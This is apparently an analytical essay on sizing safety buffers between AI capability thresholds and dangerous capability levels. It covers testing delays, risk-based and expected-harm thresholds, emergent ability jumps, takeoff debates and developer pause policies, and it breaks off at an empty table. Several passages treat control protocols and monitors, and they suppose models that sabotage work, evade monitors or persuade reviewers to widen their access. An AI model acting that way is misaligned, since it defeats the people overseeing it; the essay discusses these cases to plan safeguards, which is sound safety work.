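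Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, using a threshold of 5 and danger that rises by one level per time step. On average, the better tests detected the crossing 0.5 steps late and the weaker ones 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests missed it altogether just under 10% of the time. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.

The outcome got much worse when they cut the detection rate above level 6 to 0.1, as if evaluators could not afford to write harder tests. The better set then missed the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set 40%. When they moved the threshold above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. A company therefore needs good tests well beyond *T*, towards *B*, even though it hopes never to have a model that passes them.

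If each level of danger corresponds to a doubling of effective compute, the average delay translates to a buffer of 2^0.5, or 1.4x, with the better tests and 2^1.5, or 2.8x, with the weaker ones. But a safety buffer must cover more than the average delay. The better tests reveal 95% of crossings within 1.5 steps, so they need an allowance of 2.8x. The weaker tests never reach 95% on this scale, because they miss too many crossings completely. The allowance for delay overlaps with *H* and *U*, so a company could use it to check those terms but should not add it to them.

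The model can also guide how to divide a testing budget. If evaluators test only for dangers close to the current estimate, the estimate falls further behind the true danger. If they test only around the threshold, they may miss the trend towards it and will have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two and starting early, because a late start leaves less time to build the tests and less information about how fast danger is rising. In their simulation of competition between companies, generous early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but when the funding runs out, a large error appears just past the threshold. A good record with earlier models could therefore lead a company to trust a buffer that its newer tests no longer support.

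These results show how testing can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and real tests produce false alarms. Bova and colleagues also could not readily infer detection rates from the published Apollo Research and METR evaluations they examined.

### Spacing thresholds by risk

A buffer stated in effective compute doesn't measure how much danger lies between *T* and *B*. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the distance in units of risk. They wanted AI companies to set the threshold for the equivalent of Anthropic's level 4 at the highest risk that other industries tolerate of an accident killing at least 1,000 people. The threshold for level 3 would be one hundredth of that.

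The survey they relied on found maximum tolerable rates ranging from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in ten billion years. Britain's safety regulator set the first figure in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold, while the Czech Republic uses the second for hazardous facilities. The factor of 100 comes from the usual gap between the maximum risk regulators will tolerate and the risk they consider broadly acceptable. The authors called the proposal very tentative.

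A hundredfold difference in risk could correspond to almost any difference in capability. If risk is proportional to effective compute raised to the power *a*, the buffer in effective compute is a factor of 100^(1/*a*).

| *a* | Buffer in effective compute | Time at 9x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100x | 25 months |
| 2 | 10x | 13 months |
| 4 | 3.2x | 6 months |

In the last row, a model tested at fourfold intervals could cross the whole distance between two tests. Control protocols may well have steep curves, because risk can stay low while the monitor catches everything and then climb quickly once the model finds a way past it. The proposal also measures risk before any safeguards, so it fits an inability argument better than a control argument. Its main strength is fixing the top of the scale in absolute terms. A company that instead compares AI risk with an existing risk can choose a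 high estimate of that risk, and the danger it permits grows if the world becomes more dangerous for other reasons.

### Thresholds derived from expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and tried to derive common thresholds for misuse from the harm to be expected. For each route to harm they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

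The expected harm per year is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is this total with AI minus the total without it, adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model.

The same equation can help locate a breaking point. In the earlier example, the company tolerated failure in 10% of its safeguards tests, and the breaking point lay at 10x the present model's effective compute. Suppose the company doubles the number of tasks on which the model could attempt sabotage. To keep expected harm the same, it must halve the tolerated failure rate to 5%. On the curve fitted to those tests, this lowers the breaking point from 10x to 3.6x.

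Anterola and colleagues could assign values to the terms of the equation for cyberattacks, though most of the values were their own assumptions. They estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm if the public could use it freely. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

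Their proposed minimum threshold for cyber capability, which does not depend on those figures, applies once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using a fixed amount of computation, at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. This means the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero. A model that succeeded in two of ten attempts would meet this requirement, because its interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

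A lower bound on the success rate guards against false alarms, but a safety buffer has to guard against missed dangers, so a developer that wanted to act early would look at the upper bound. With the interval they use, a single success puts the lower bound above zero. A model that fails all ten attempts would not meet the threshold, even though its true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5% at the same confidence.

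Their data also show that a partial score can give little warning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April, averaged 22 steps and finished six times out of ten. A developer that had treated completing half of the steps as a safe margin would have had about two months before the release of a model that could finish the attack.

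For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not set a numerical threshold. Sophisticated attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against real attacks, and no existing test is hard enough, independently validated, and broad enough to cover the whole route to harm. For automated AI research, they proposed a threshold at which a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. If the trend were 9x a year, effective compute would rise almost 16-fold in those three months. That is more than twice the 6.9x from the growth terms in the first example, so a company that waited to confirm the acceleration would need a large buffer already in place.

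### The cost of a buffer that is too large or too small

With a breaking point at ten times the present model's effective compute and a required buffer of 170x, the threshold should be a seventeenth of the present model's effective compute. If effective compute grows 9x a year, the company should have acted about 16 months ago. Many companies that did the calculation honestly might get a similar answer, and they would be tempted to adjust the assumptions until the threshold was above their present model.

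An oversized buffer can delay useful models and require expensive safeguards for models that don't need them. If alarms keep going off well before any danger, staff may also stop taking them seriously. Bova and colleagues list the dismissal of early warnings as false alarms among the ways that testing fails, and consider it common when a deadline is close. A buffer that is too small does no harm until the safeguards fail, so its risk is easy to underrate.

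A rough calculation can compare the two. At 9x growth a year, each doubling of the buffer means acting 3.8 months earlier. If acting means a pause, the damage from a failure can be measured in years of equally bad delay. The other terms keep their earlier values, and only the allowance for error, *U*, changes.

| *U* | Chance that the errors exceed it | The last doubling is worthwhile if a failure is as bad as |
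|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 17.5% | |
| 5x | 5.0% | 2.5 years of delay |
| 10x | 0.9% | 8 years |
| 20x | 0.1% | 38 years |
| 40x | 0.01% | 300 years |

Even the 5x allowance is too much for an expensive outage that might set a company back by months, but 20x or 40x is easier to defend for a catastrophe that kills thousands. The damage has to be more than a hundred times as great to justify raising the allowance from 5x to 40x. The bottom rows are the least reliable because they depend on the shape of the tail.

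Delay does less harm if the company can strengthen its safeguards while it keeps working, which makes every doubling of the buffer easier to justify. The public also loses from delay, since people wait longer for any good the model would do. But the company bears much of the loss from waiting, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the size of the buffer. A company that counts only its own losses might stop at a buffer of 5x where the public would want 40x.

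## Whether any buffer can cover a sudden jump

A company that adds a factor of 5 or 40 to its buffer for errors still assumes that capability grows at a roughly steady rate. A sudden jump would break that assumption, and the model could cross the whole buffer between two tests, before anyone had a result to act on. A buffer may still be worth setting even if jumps can be of any size, because people use the word "jump" for at least four different things, and some of them are much easier to guard against than others.

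### Four kinds of jump

| What people call a jump | What happens | Would testing more often catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, continuous rise | Capability passes through every level, but quickly | Yes, if the tests come faster than the rise |
| Scoring artefact | Capability rises steadily, but the test gives no credit for partial success | No, but better scoring would |
| New training method | The first model trained the new way lands far above the trend | Only once that training has begun |
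| Gain unlocked by better tools | The model stays the same while the software around it improves | Only if testers try the new tools |

When capability rises steeply, whether a buffer is large enough depends on how often the company tests. If effective compute grows 16-fold at a steady rate over three months, a company that tests quarterly sees a single 16-fold increase, while one that tests monthly sees three increases of about 2.5-fold each. With a sixfold buffer, the company testing quarterly would discover the growth only after it had exceeded the buffer, while the company testing monthly would still have time to act.

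Reasoning models are the clearest example of a new training method. The best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index scored 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, so those six months brought about 19 months of progress at the earlier rate. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where 10 points equal a fourfold rise in effective compute, the gain equals an almost sixfold rise, which is nearly all of Anthropic's 2023 buffer. A company that tested GPT-4o every week would not have detected the gain, because it came in a different model.

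*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) documents a gain of the last kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public version of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when run with the benchmark's official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. Repeating the official test every week would have kept giving a score of about 13%.

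### The debate over emergent abilities

The debate over whether language models' abilities jump as the models grow began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

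Asking a model to reason step by step did not beat ordinary prompting until models had used about 10²³ operations in training. A tester who tried this elicitation technique on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless. Experts also misread failures. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and no significant change in architecture.

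In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets each part of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all *L* parts are right. If the errors are independent,

P(full marks) = *p*^*L*

The same formula applies to the simulated 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used for their cyber threshold. In this invented example, each row halves the error rate at every step:

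| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 67% |

The model improves by the same proportion each time. But a tester who allowed ten attempts would probably see no successes in the first two rows, about two in the third and four in the fourth, and might well call that a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. Larger tests showed that the smaller models had been slightly better than chance. The researchers also made image models seem to acquire an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

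This is only partly reassuring for a developer setting a buffer. The developer should score each step separately, because the error rate per step gives a warning that the total does not. But an attacker also needs every step to work, so the sharp rise in the table correctly describes the growth in danger even though it misrepresents how fast the model's skill is improving.

The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as a cause and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still began to climb only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable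 for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models got larger, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. For some tasks, the shape of the curve changed when a different team ran the experiment with a slightly different setup.

Chance also affects whether a capability appears to jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when researchers trained the same small model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point, the results fell into a high group and a low group. Gains across a series of increasingly large models can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on which group each model lands in.

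In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten versions each of five small language models and recorded when each version learned to continue a repeated sequence. Different versions learned to do this at different times, larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. These copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps.

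The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the last saved version before the jump, most of the ability appeared at once. So one model can have an ability that another with the same effective compute lacks. A developer therefore has to test each model it trains instead of relying on results from a near-identical one.

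### Predicting an ability before it appears

Forecasters have done better with average scores than with particular abilities. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in a well-known programming test, and agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored recent gains from giving models more computation while they answer.

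Small experiments can also help predict how large models will perform. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study of training data selection in which continuous scores made five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss also tracks ability closely across model sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stay the same. The relationship no longer holds when a developer changes its data from one model to the next.

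In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) more ambitiously tried to predict when one ability would appear in one training run. The ability was copying from earlier in a text, by finding a previous occurrence of the current word and repeating what came after it. Earlier research had shown that a model first develops a simpler component that looks at the preceding word. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points and measured when that component formed.

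The component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. Across the 30 runs, the order in which the component appeared almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability did, with a correlation of 0.977. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already emerging. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on ten new runs with a wider model and ten with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted window in all ten runs with the wider model and nine of the ten with the different language.

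Across 80 runs, the warning sign came at a nearly constant fraction of the time to the event:

*t*(event) ≈ 1.19 × *t*(warning)

If the same rule held for a frontier model and the warning came on day 50 of training, the developer would have until about day 60.

Howe also tried to break the rule with a language in which looking at the preceding word was useful for another reason. The component formed in all ten runs where the copying ability could not develop, so the rule gave a false alarm in each. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early behavioural sign.

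The work is a single-author preprint that studied tiny models and an ability whose workings researchers already understood. To forecast when a model will be able to evade a monitor, researchers would first have to identify the components that evasion requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such abilities easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the leaps in ability are.

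### A leap on one test and a steady trend on another

ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which OpenAI changed its settings, tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of games it has never seen, without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7% with the same kind of software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

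The rise looks less abrupt on a log-odds scale, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

| OpenAI model | Released in 2026 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | +0.5 |

On the log-odds scale, the two increases are the same size, though the earlier one took eleven weeks and the later one eight. In July, extending a straight line through the first two raw scores would have predicted 13% for Astra. Doing the same on the log-odds scale would have predicted 44%, which is still too low but would have been enough to make a company test early. Three points don't establish a trend, and the score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not how often it succeeds. Still, the figures fit a steep continuous rise better than a sudden jump.

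Better test software produced part of the publicized jump. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. The new model accounts for 55 of the 92 points between the two scores, and the better software accounts for the other 37. Astra still scored 96.7% with the better software and no extra reasoning, but only 17.5% with the standard software and low reasoning effort. A developer that had run only the last of these tests would have badly underestimated the model.

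Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and Epoch put Astra at 167 in September, a rate of 14.5 points a year. Counting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the rate is about 16.

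The two results are compatible because when scores on one test in the index rise sharply, scores on others barely move. Scores on each test rise steeply at some point, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may be particularly steep. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A dangerous ability could increase as suddenly as the score on a single test, so a developer that watches only the index could miss it.

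Cyber capability shows a third pattern, in which the trend kept getting steeper. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and that it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the February estimate covers tasks a model completes 80% of the time within a fixed limit on how much it can read and write. A model with a higher limit may complete longer tasks.

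A company that had set a buffer of two doublings in task length would have expected it to last 16 months on the November estimate and 9.4 months on the February one. The revision alone would have shortened the expected time by about 40%, before either of the two faster models appeared.

### Abrupt or continuous progress

An older disagreement about how abruptly AI will become powerful underlies these measurements. Soares's sharp left turn is one prediction of abrupt change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gave an earlier argument for it in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change separated a reaction that died out from one that kept growing.

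The mathematics is short. If each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements, then one improvement produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and it has no limit when *k* is 1. A smooth rise in *k* can therefore cause an abrupt rise in the total.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI progress would be continuous. He expected AI to transform the economy quickly by historical standards but with visible intermediate stages, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one. His main reason was that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before someone builds a system with an enormous effect, someone else will probably have built a slightly worse one with a somewhat smaller effect.

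People who expect a sudden jump cite human evolution, because human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar, yet only humans developed science and technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for anything like technological ability, so they are a poor guide to what happens just before success. He argues that AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so their weaker systems should already be useful.

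Yudkowsky in effect answered this in 2026, when he commented on OpenAI's loss curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where. That year, the Epoch index behaved much as Christiano would expect, while the ARC-AGI-3 results gave some support to Yudkowsky's point about individual abilities.

The reactor formula also shows how both could be right. If *k* rises steadily by 0.1 a year, amplification reaches tenfold a full year before the process runs away, but reaches hundredfold only about five weeks before. There are intermediate stages, as Christiano says, but the last of them are much too short for a company to track with risk reports published every three to six months.

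### How large a jump the buffer would have to cover

The dispute matters for the size of a buffer because it is partly about how often very large jumps occur. Let *J* be the factor by which capability outgrows its trend between two tests, and let *x* be the part of the buffer set aside for this, on top of the allowances for ordinary growth and error. Two simple assumptions are

P(*J* > *x*) = 1/*x* or P(*J* > *x*) = 1/*x*²

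Under the first, large jumps are fairly common. Under the second, they become rare much faster.

| Part of the buffer for jumps | Chance of failure per interval if 1/*x* | If 1/*x*² |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 17% | 2.8% |
| 32x | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 36x | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 1,000x | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

To keep the chance of failure to 0.1% per interval, a company needs a buffer for jumps of about 1,000x under the first assumption and 32x under the second. At ninefold growth a year, it would have to act 38 or 19 months earlier, respectively. The risk also accumulates across intervals, so a company that tests quarterly and reserves 6x for jumps has a 52% chance of at least one failure within a year under the first assumption and 11% under the second.

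Past experience can't tell the company which assumption is closer to the truth. Suppose it has gone through ten intervals without a jump larger than its buffer. The highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 26%. With a 6x allowance, ten clean intervals would happen 16% of the time under the first assumption and 75% of the time under the second. They favour the second by less than five to one, which someone who began with strong reasons to expect jumps could fairly treat as weak evidence.

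The company would need 17 quarterly intervals without a failure, more than four years, to reject the first assumption at the usual 95% level. To show directly that failures happen in fewer than 0.1% of intervals, it would need about 3,000 such intervals, or 750 years.

Smaller jumps offer a quicker way to test which assumption is right. Under the first, half of jumps above 2x will also exceed 4x, while under the second only a quarter will. A researcher would still need about two dozen jumps above 2x to have a good chance of telling the two apart, and there are few candidates so far. On the illustrative conversion, o1 and the models just before it were about 3.3x above the old trend after six months. Jumps of that size would occur in 30% of intervals under the first assumption and 9% under the second. A new training method could also produce jumps that follow neither pattern, and counting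 past jumps would not help in that case.

### Three ways to depend less on the buffer

Even under the less favourable assumption, a 6x buffer is enough in 83% of intervals, so a buffer does offer some protection against jumps. But no buffer of practical size can guarantee 99.9% protection, and a system whose abilities generalise as abruptly as Soares expects might exceed 1,000x as easily as 6x. A company therefore also needs a way to limit either the jump or its consequences.

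A company can begin by taking smaller steps in training, with a test after each one. If a training run would raise effective compute 100-fold, ten equal steps would raise it by about 1.6x each. This works well against a steep continuous rise, but individual abilities can appear within a very small part of a run. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, the change usually took place within 1,000 steps out of 143,000, or 0.7% of training. No company could stop for a month-long evaluation every 1,000 steps. It could run quick automatic checks on every saved copy and reserve the full evaluation for copies that look different, but such checks detect only the abilities someone thought to include. Smaller steps also don't address capability gains from tools that improve after training.

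A second option is to choose safeguards whose success depends less on how skilled the model is. The earlier example fitted a curve to the failure rate of a control protocol, with a slope β of about 0.74. The rate was 2% for the present model, and the company could tolerate 10%. A flatter curve gives very different results:

| Slope β | Breaking point | Failure rate after a 100-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
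| 0.74 | 10x | 38% |
| 0.37 | 100x | 10% |
| 0.20 | almost 5,000x | 5% |

Halving the slope squares the distance to the breaking point without delaying the model. Under the 1/*x* assumption, the chance that a jump from the present level reaches that point then falls from 10% to 1%.

A monitor that has to understand the model's code probably loses effectiveness quickly as the model becomes more capable, because it fails once the code is too sophisticated for it. Backups that the model cannot alter should lose effectiveness more gradually, since restoring them doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack at the time. Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, and it plans to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for problems. A company can re-examine such logs later with a better monitor, but this doesn't help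 if the harm is already permanent.

A developer can estimate the slope from tests against its older models, but it can't confirm that the curve stays flat far beyond its strongest model.

Limits on what the model can access still apply if every other safeguard fails. In the expected-harm equation, a jump in capability that raises the chance of success from 2% to 100% multiplies expected harm by 50, and further gains in skill can't raise that chance. If the company has restricted access so tightly that even 50 times the present expected harm would be acceptable, no jump can push expected harm above an acceptable level, as long as the number of attempts and the kind of damage stay the same. Anthropic recommends limiting access in this way by dividing its internal systems into compartments, so that models have fewer opportunities for sabotage.

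This is the best of the three answers to a jump of unknown size, but it also reduces the model's useful work the most. It depends on the company having correctly listed the routes to harm. If a model suddenly became able to persuade its reviewers to widen its access, for example, both the damage and the chance of success would rise, and the calculation would no longer hold. The restrictions also have to be in place before anyone knows a jump has happened, so a company would have to apply them to each new model from the start of training and relax them only as test results came in.

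## Acting when the buffer is used up

A developer that relaxes a new model's restrictions as test results come in has to decide beforehand what will make it test again and what it must do if the safety buffer turns out to be gone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training or held back models, but mostly because something had gone wrong.

### What should start a new round of tests

Anthropic's triggers are a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. These suit a model that improves in the ordinary way, but other events can shrink the buffer just as much.

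| Event | Effect on the buffer | Why a test schedule based on compute may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Raises *M* | It should not miss this |
| Several months pass | Better prompts and fine-tuning raise *M* | Training compute may be unchanged |
| New training method | May raise *M* by a large step | Pretraining loss may be unchanged |
| New tools or access | Raises *M* or lowers *B* | The model is the same |
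| New monitoring model, or fewer alerts read | Moves *B* | The untrusted model is the same |
| Incident | Shows that an estimate of *M* or *B* was wrong | The last test gave no warning |

A company can respond to a new training method before training a model with it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily people could still monitor the resulting model, before adding them to training. Under European rules, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if later training changes a model's capabilities or if new tool integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

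Changing the monitor can use up part of the buffer because it moves the breaking point. In the earlier example, the safeguards failed in 2% of tests, the company could tolerate 10%, and the breaking point was at ten times the present model's effective compute. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper monitor and the failure rate rises to 4%. On the same curve, the breaking point falls to about 3.8 times the present model's effective compute. The switch uses up as much of the buffer as a 2.6-fold rise in effective compute would, which is more than five months of progress at 9x a year. If the company tests at every fourfold rise, the model could pass the breaking point before the next test.

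Even a better monitor needs a new test, because it may miss some kinds of sabotage that the old one caught. The company would need more than a thousand tests of each monitor to reliably distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 2% one. The company can get a quicker answer by running the new monitor on the attacks its red team recorded last time. But the red team designed those attacks to get past the old monitor, so the new one will probably look better than it is.

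After an incident, a developer needs a different test because the existing one failed to predict the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new types of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also lists incident investigations as evidence for its risk assessments.

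Small changes can add up without setting off any of these triggers. If each of ten changes brings the model and the breaking point 10% closer together, their combined effect is a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A company could catch this by multiplying together the factors for all changes since the last full test, and testing again when the product reaches its usual testing interval.

### The response rules of 2023

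Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do if a model triggered one of its early tests. If the containment measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would make sure they were active and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and analyse the model.

| What the analysis finds | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
| The test was too conservative and the model is not close to the next level | Write new tests, update the policy, then resume training |
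| The model is close to the next level | Resume only after defining that level and putting its containment measures in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down access to the weights immediately, decide whether to delete them, then investigate and revise the policy |

In the last case, the chief executive and the head of information security would help decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. Locking down the weights makes theft harder, but a company that relies on a control protocol must also stop the model from acting and search its past work for sabotage, because the model may have had access to internal systems for weeks.

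The rules also covered a model already in service that proved more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected to withdraw such a model only rarely. But in the worst case only a factor of 1.5 remained, so that expectation held only if the tests had underestimated the model's capability by less than that.

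Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to test its procedures for carrying one out. Without such preparation, a company might be unable to afford a pause that its own rules require.

### When a developer calls the test too conservative

A developer needs a way to correct a test that triggers a pause too early. If the developer meant the trigger to sit six times below the dangerous level but it actually sits thirty times below, pausing delays useful work for little benefit. Before resuming training, Anthropic had to get its board's approval for the policy update and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

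The weakness of this route is that the company mainly reviews tests that have triggered. Tests that are too strict trigger early and the company corrects them, while lenient ones don't trigger until the model is close to the danger or past it. Suppose a set of tests has a typical buffer of 6x, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2 in either direction. If the company finds every test with a larger buffer and resets it to exactly 6x, the average buffer falls to about 4.5x, even though each correction was accurate. About 28% of the tests have buffers smaller than the fourfold testing interval, and these corrections don't change them.

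The developer also has a motive to find the test too strict, since the alternative is a costly pause. Each increase in the threshold might look modest to the people approving it, but if three successive reviews each raise it by 50% and the breaking point has not moved, a 6x buffer shrinks to about 1.8x.

An outsider can tell whether a developer raised a threshold to correct it or for convenience by asking what the developer has learned about the point where control measures fail. An experiment showing that a real attack is harder than expected would justify a higher threshold, whether or not the current model had set off the test. A good record in ordinary use would not justify one, because the model may not have attempted an attack. The developer could also review a random sample of the tests the model passed, so that lenient tests get the same scrutiny as strict ones.

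A competitor's behaviour is a poor reason to change the threshold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a release does not change the point at which OpenAI's own safeguards fail. It may make a pause less useful, but if OpenAI continues for that reason, it should say that it is accepting a smaller buffer. In 2023 Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the comparison when it judged how much danger its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

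Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

### Shorter steps and interim measures

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if a model tested just below a threshold, the official in charge could limit the next training step to less than the usual fourfold rise instead of stopping training altogether. If the model is at 0.9 times the threshold and the breaking point is at six times the threshold, a fourfold step would take the model to 3.6 times the threshold, leaving a factor of 1.7 before the breaking point. A 1.5-fold step would take it to only 1.35 times the threshold, leaving a factor of 4.4. At ninefold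 growth a year, the next test would come about two months after the start of the smaller step, instead of seven or eight.

If a model had crossed the threshold and the stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It could block some responses, send questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model, make automated monitoring more sensitive, or move the weights to an isolated network. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause pretraining of any new model that had become as capable as the one needing stronger security.

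A company relying on a control protocol could similarly give sensitive coding work to an older model and have engineers read every alert. When measures take effect quickly, the buffer has to cover less capability growth. In the earlier calculation, a two-month response required an extra factor of 1.44, while a one-week response would require only 1.04. But the company has to show that the temporary arrangement works as well as the permanent one, with very little time to test it.

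### Anthropic's conditional commitment to delay

In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic would delay in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument. It would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

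The 2023 commitment depended on Anthropic's own model and safeguards. The new one also depends on facts about competitors, which the company admits it will often be unable to establish. If two evenly matched developers both had models beyond the breaking point and neither could show that the risk was contained, neither condition would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to pause.

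### What developers did in 2026

Both companies acted several times in the second half of the year.

| Date | Action | Cause |
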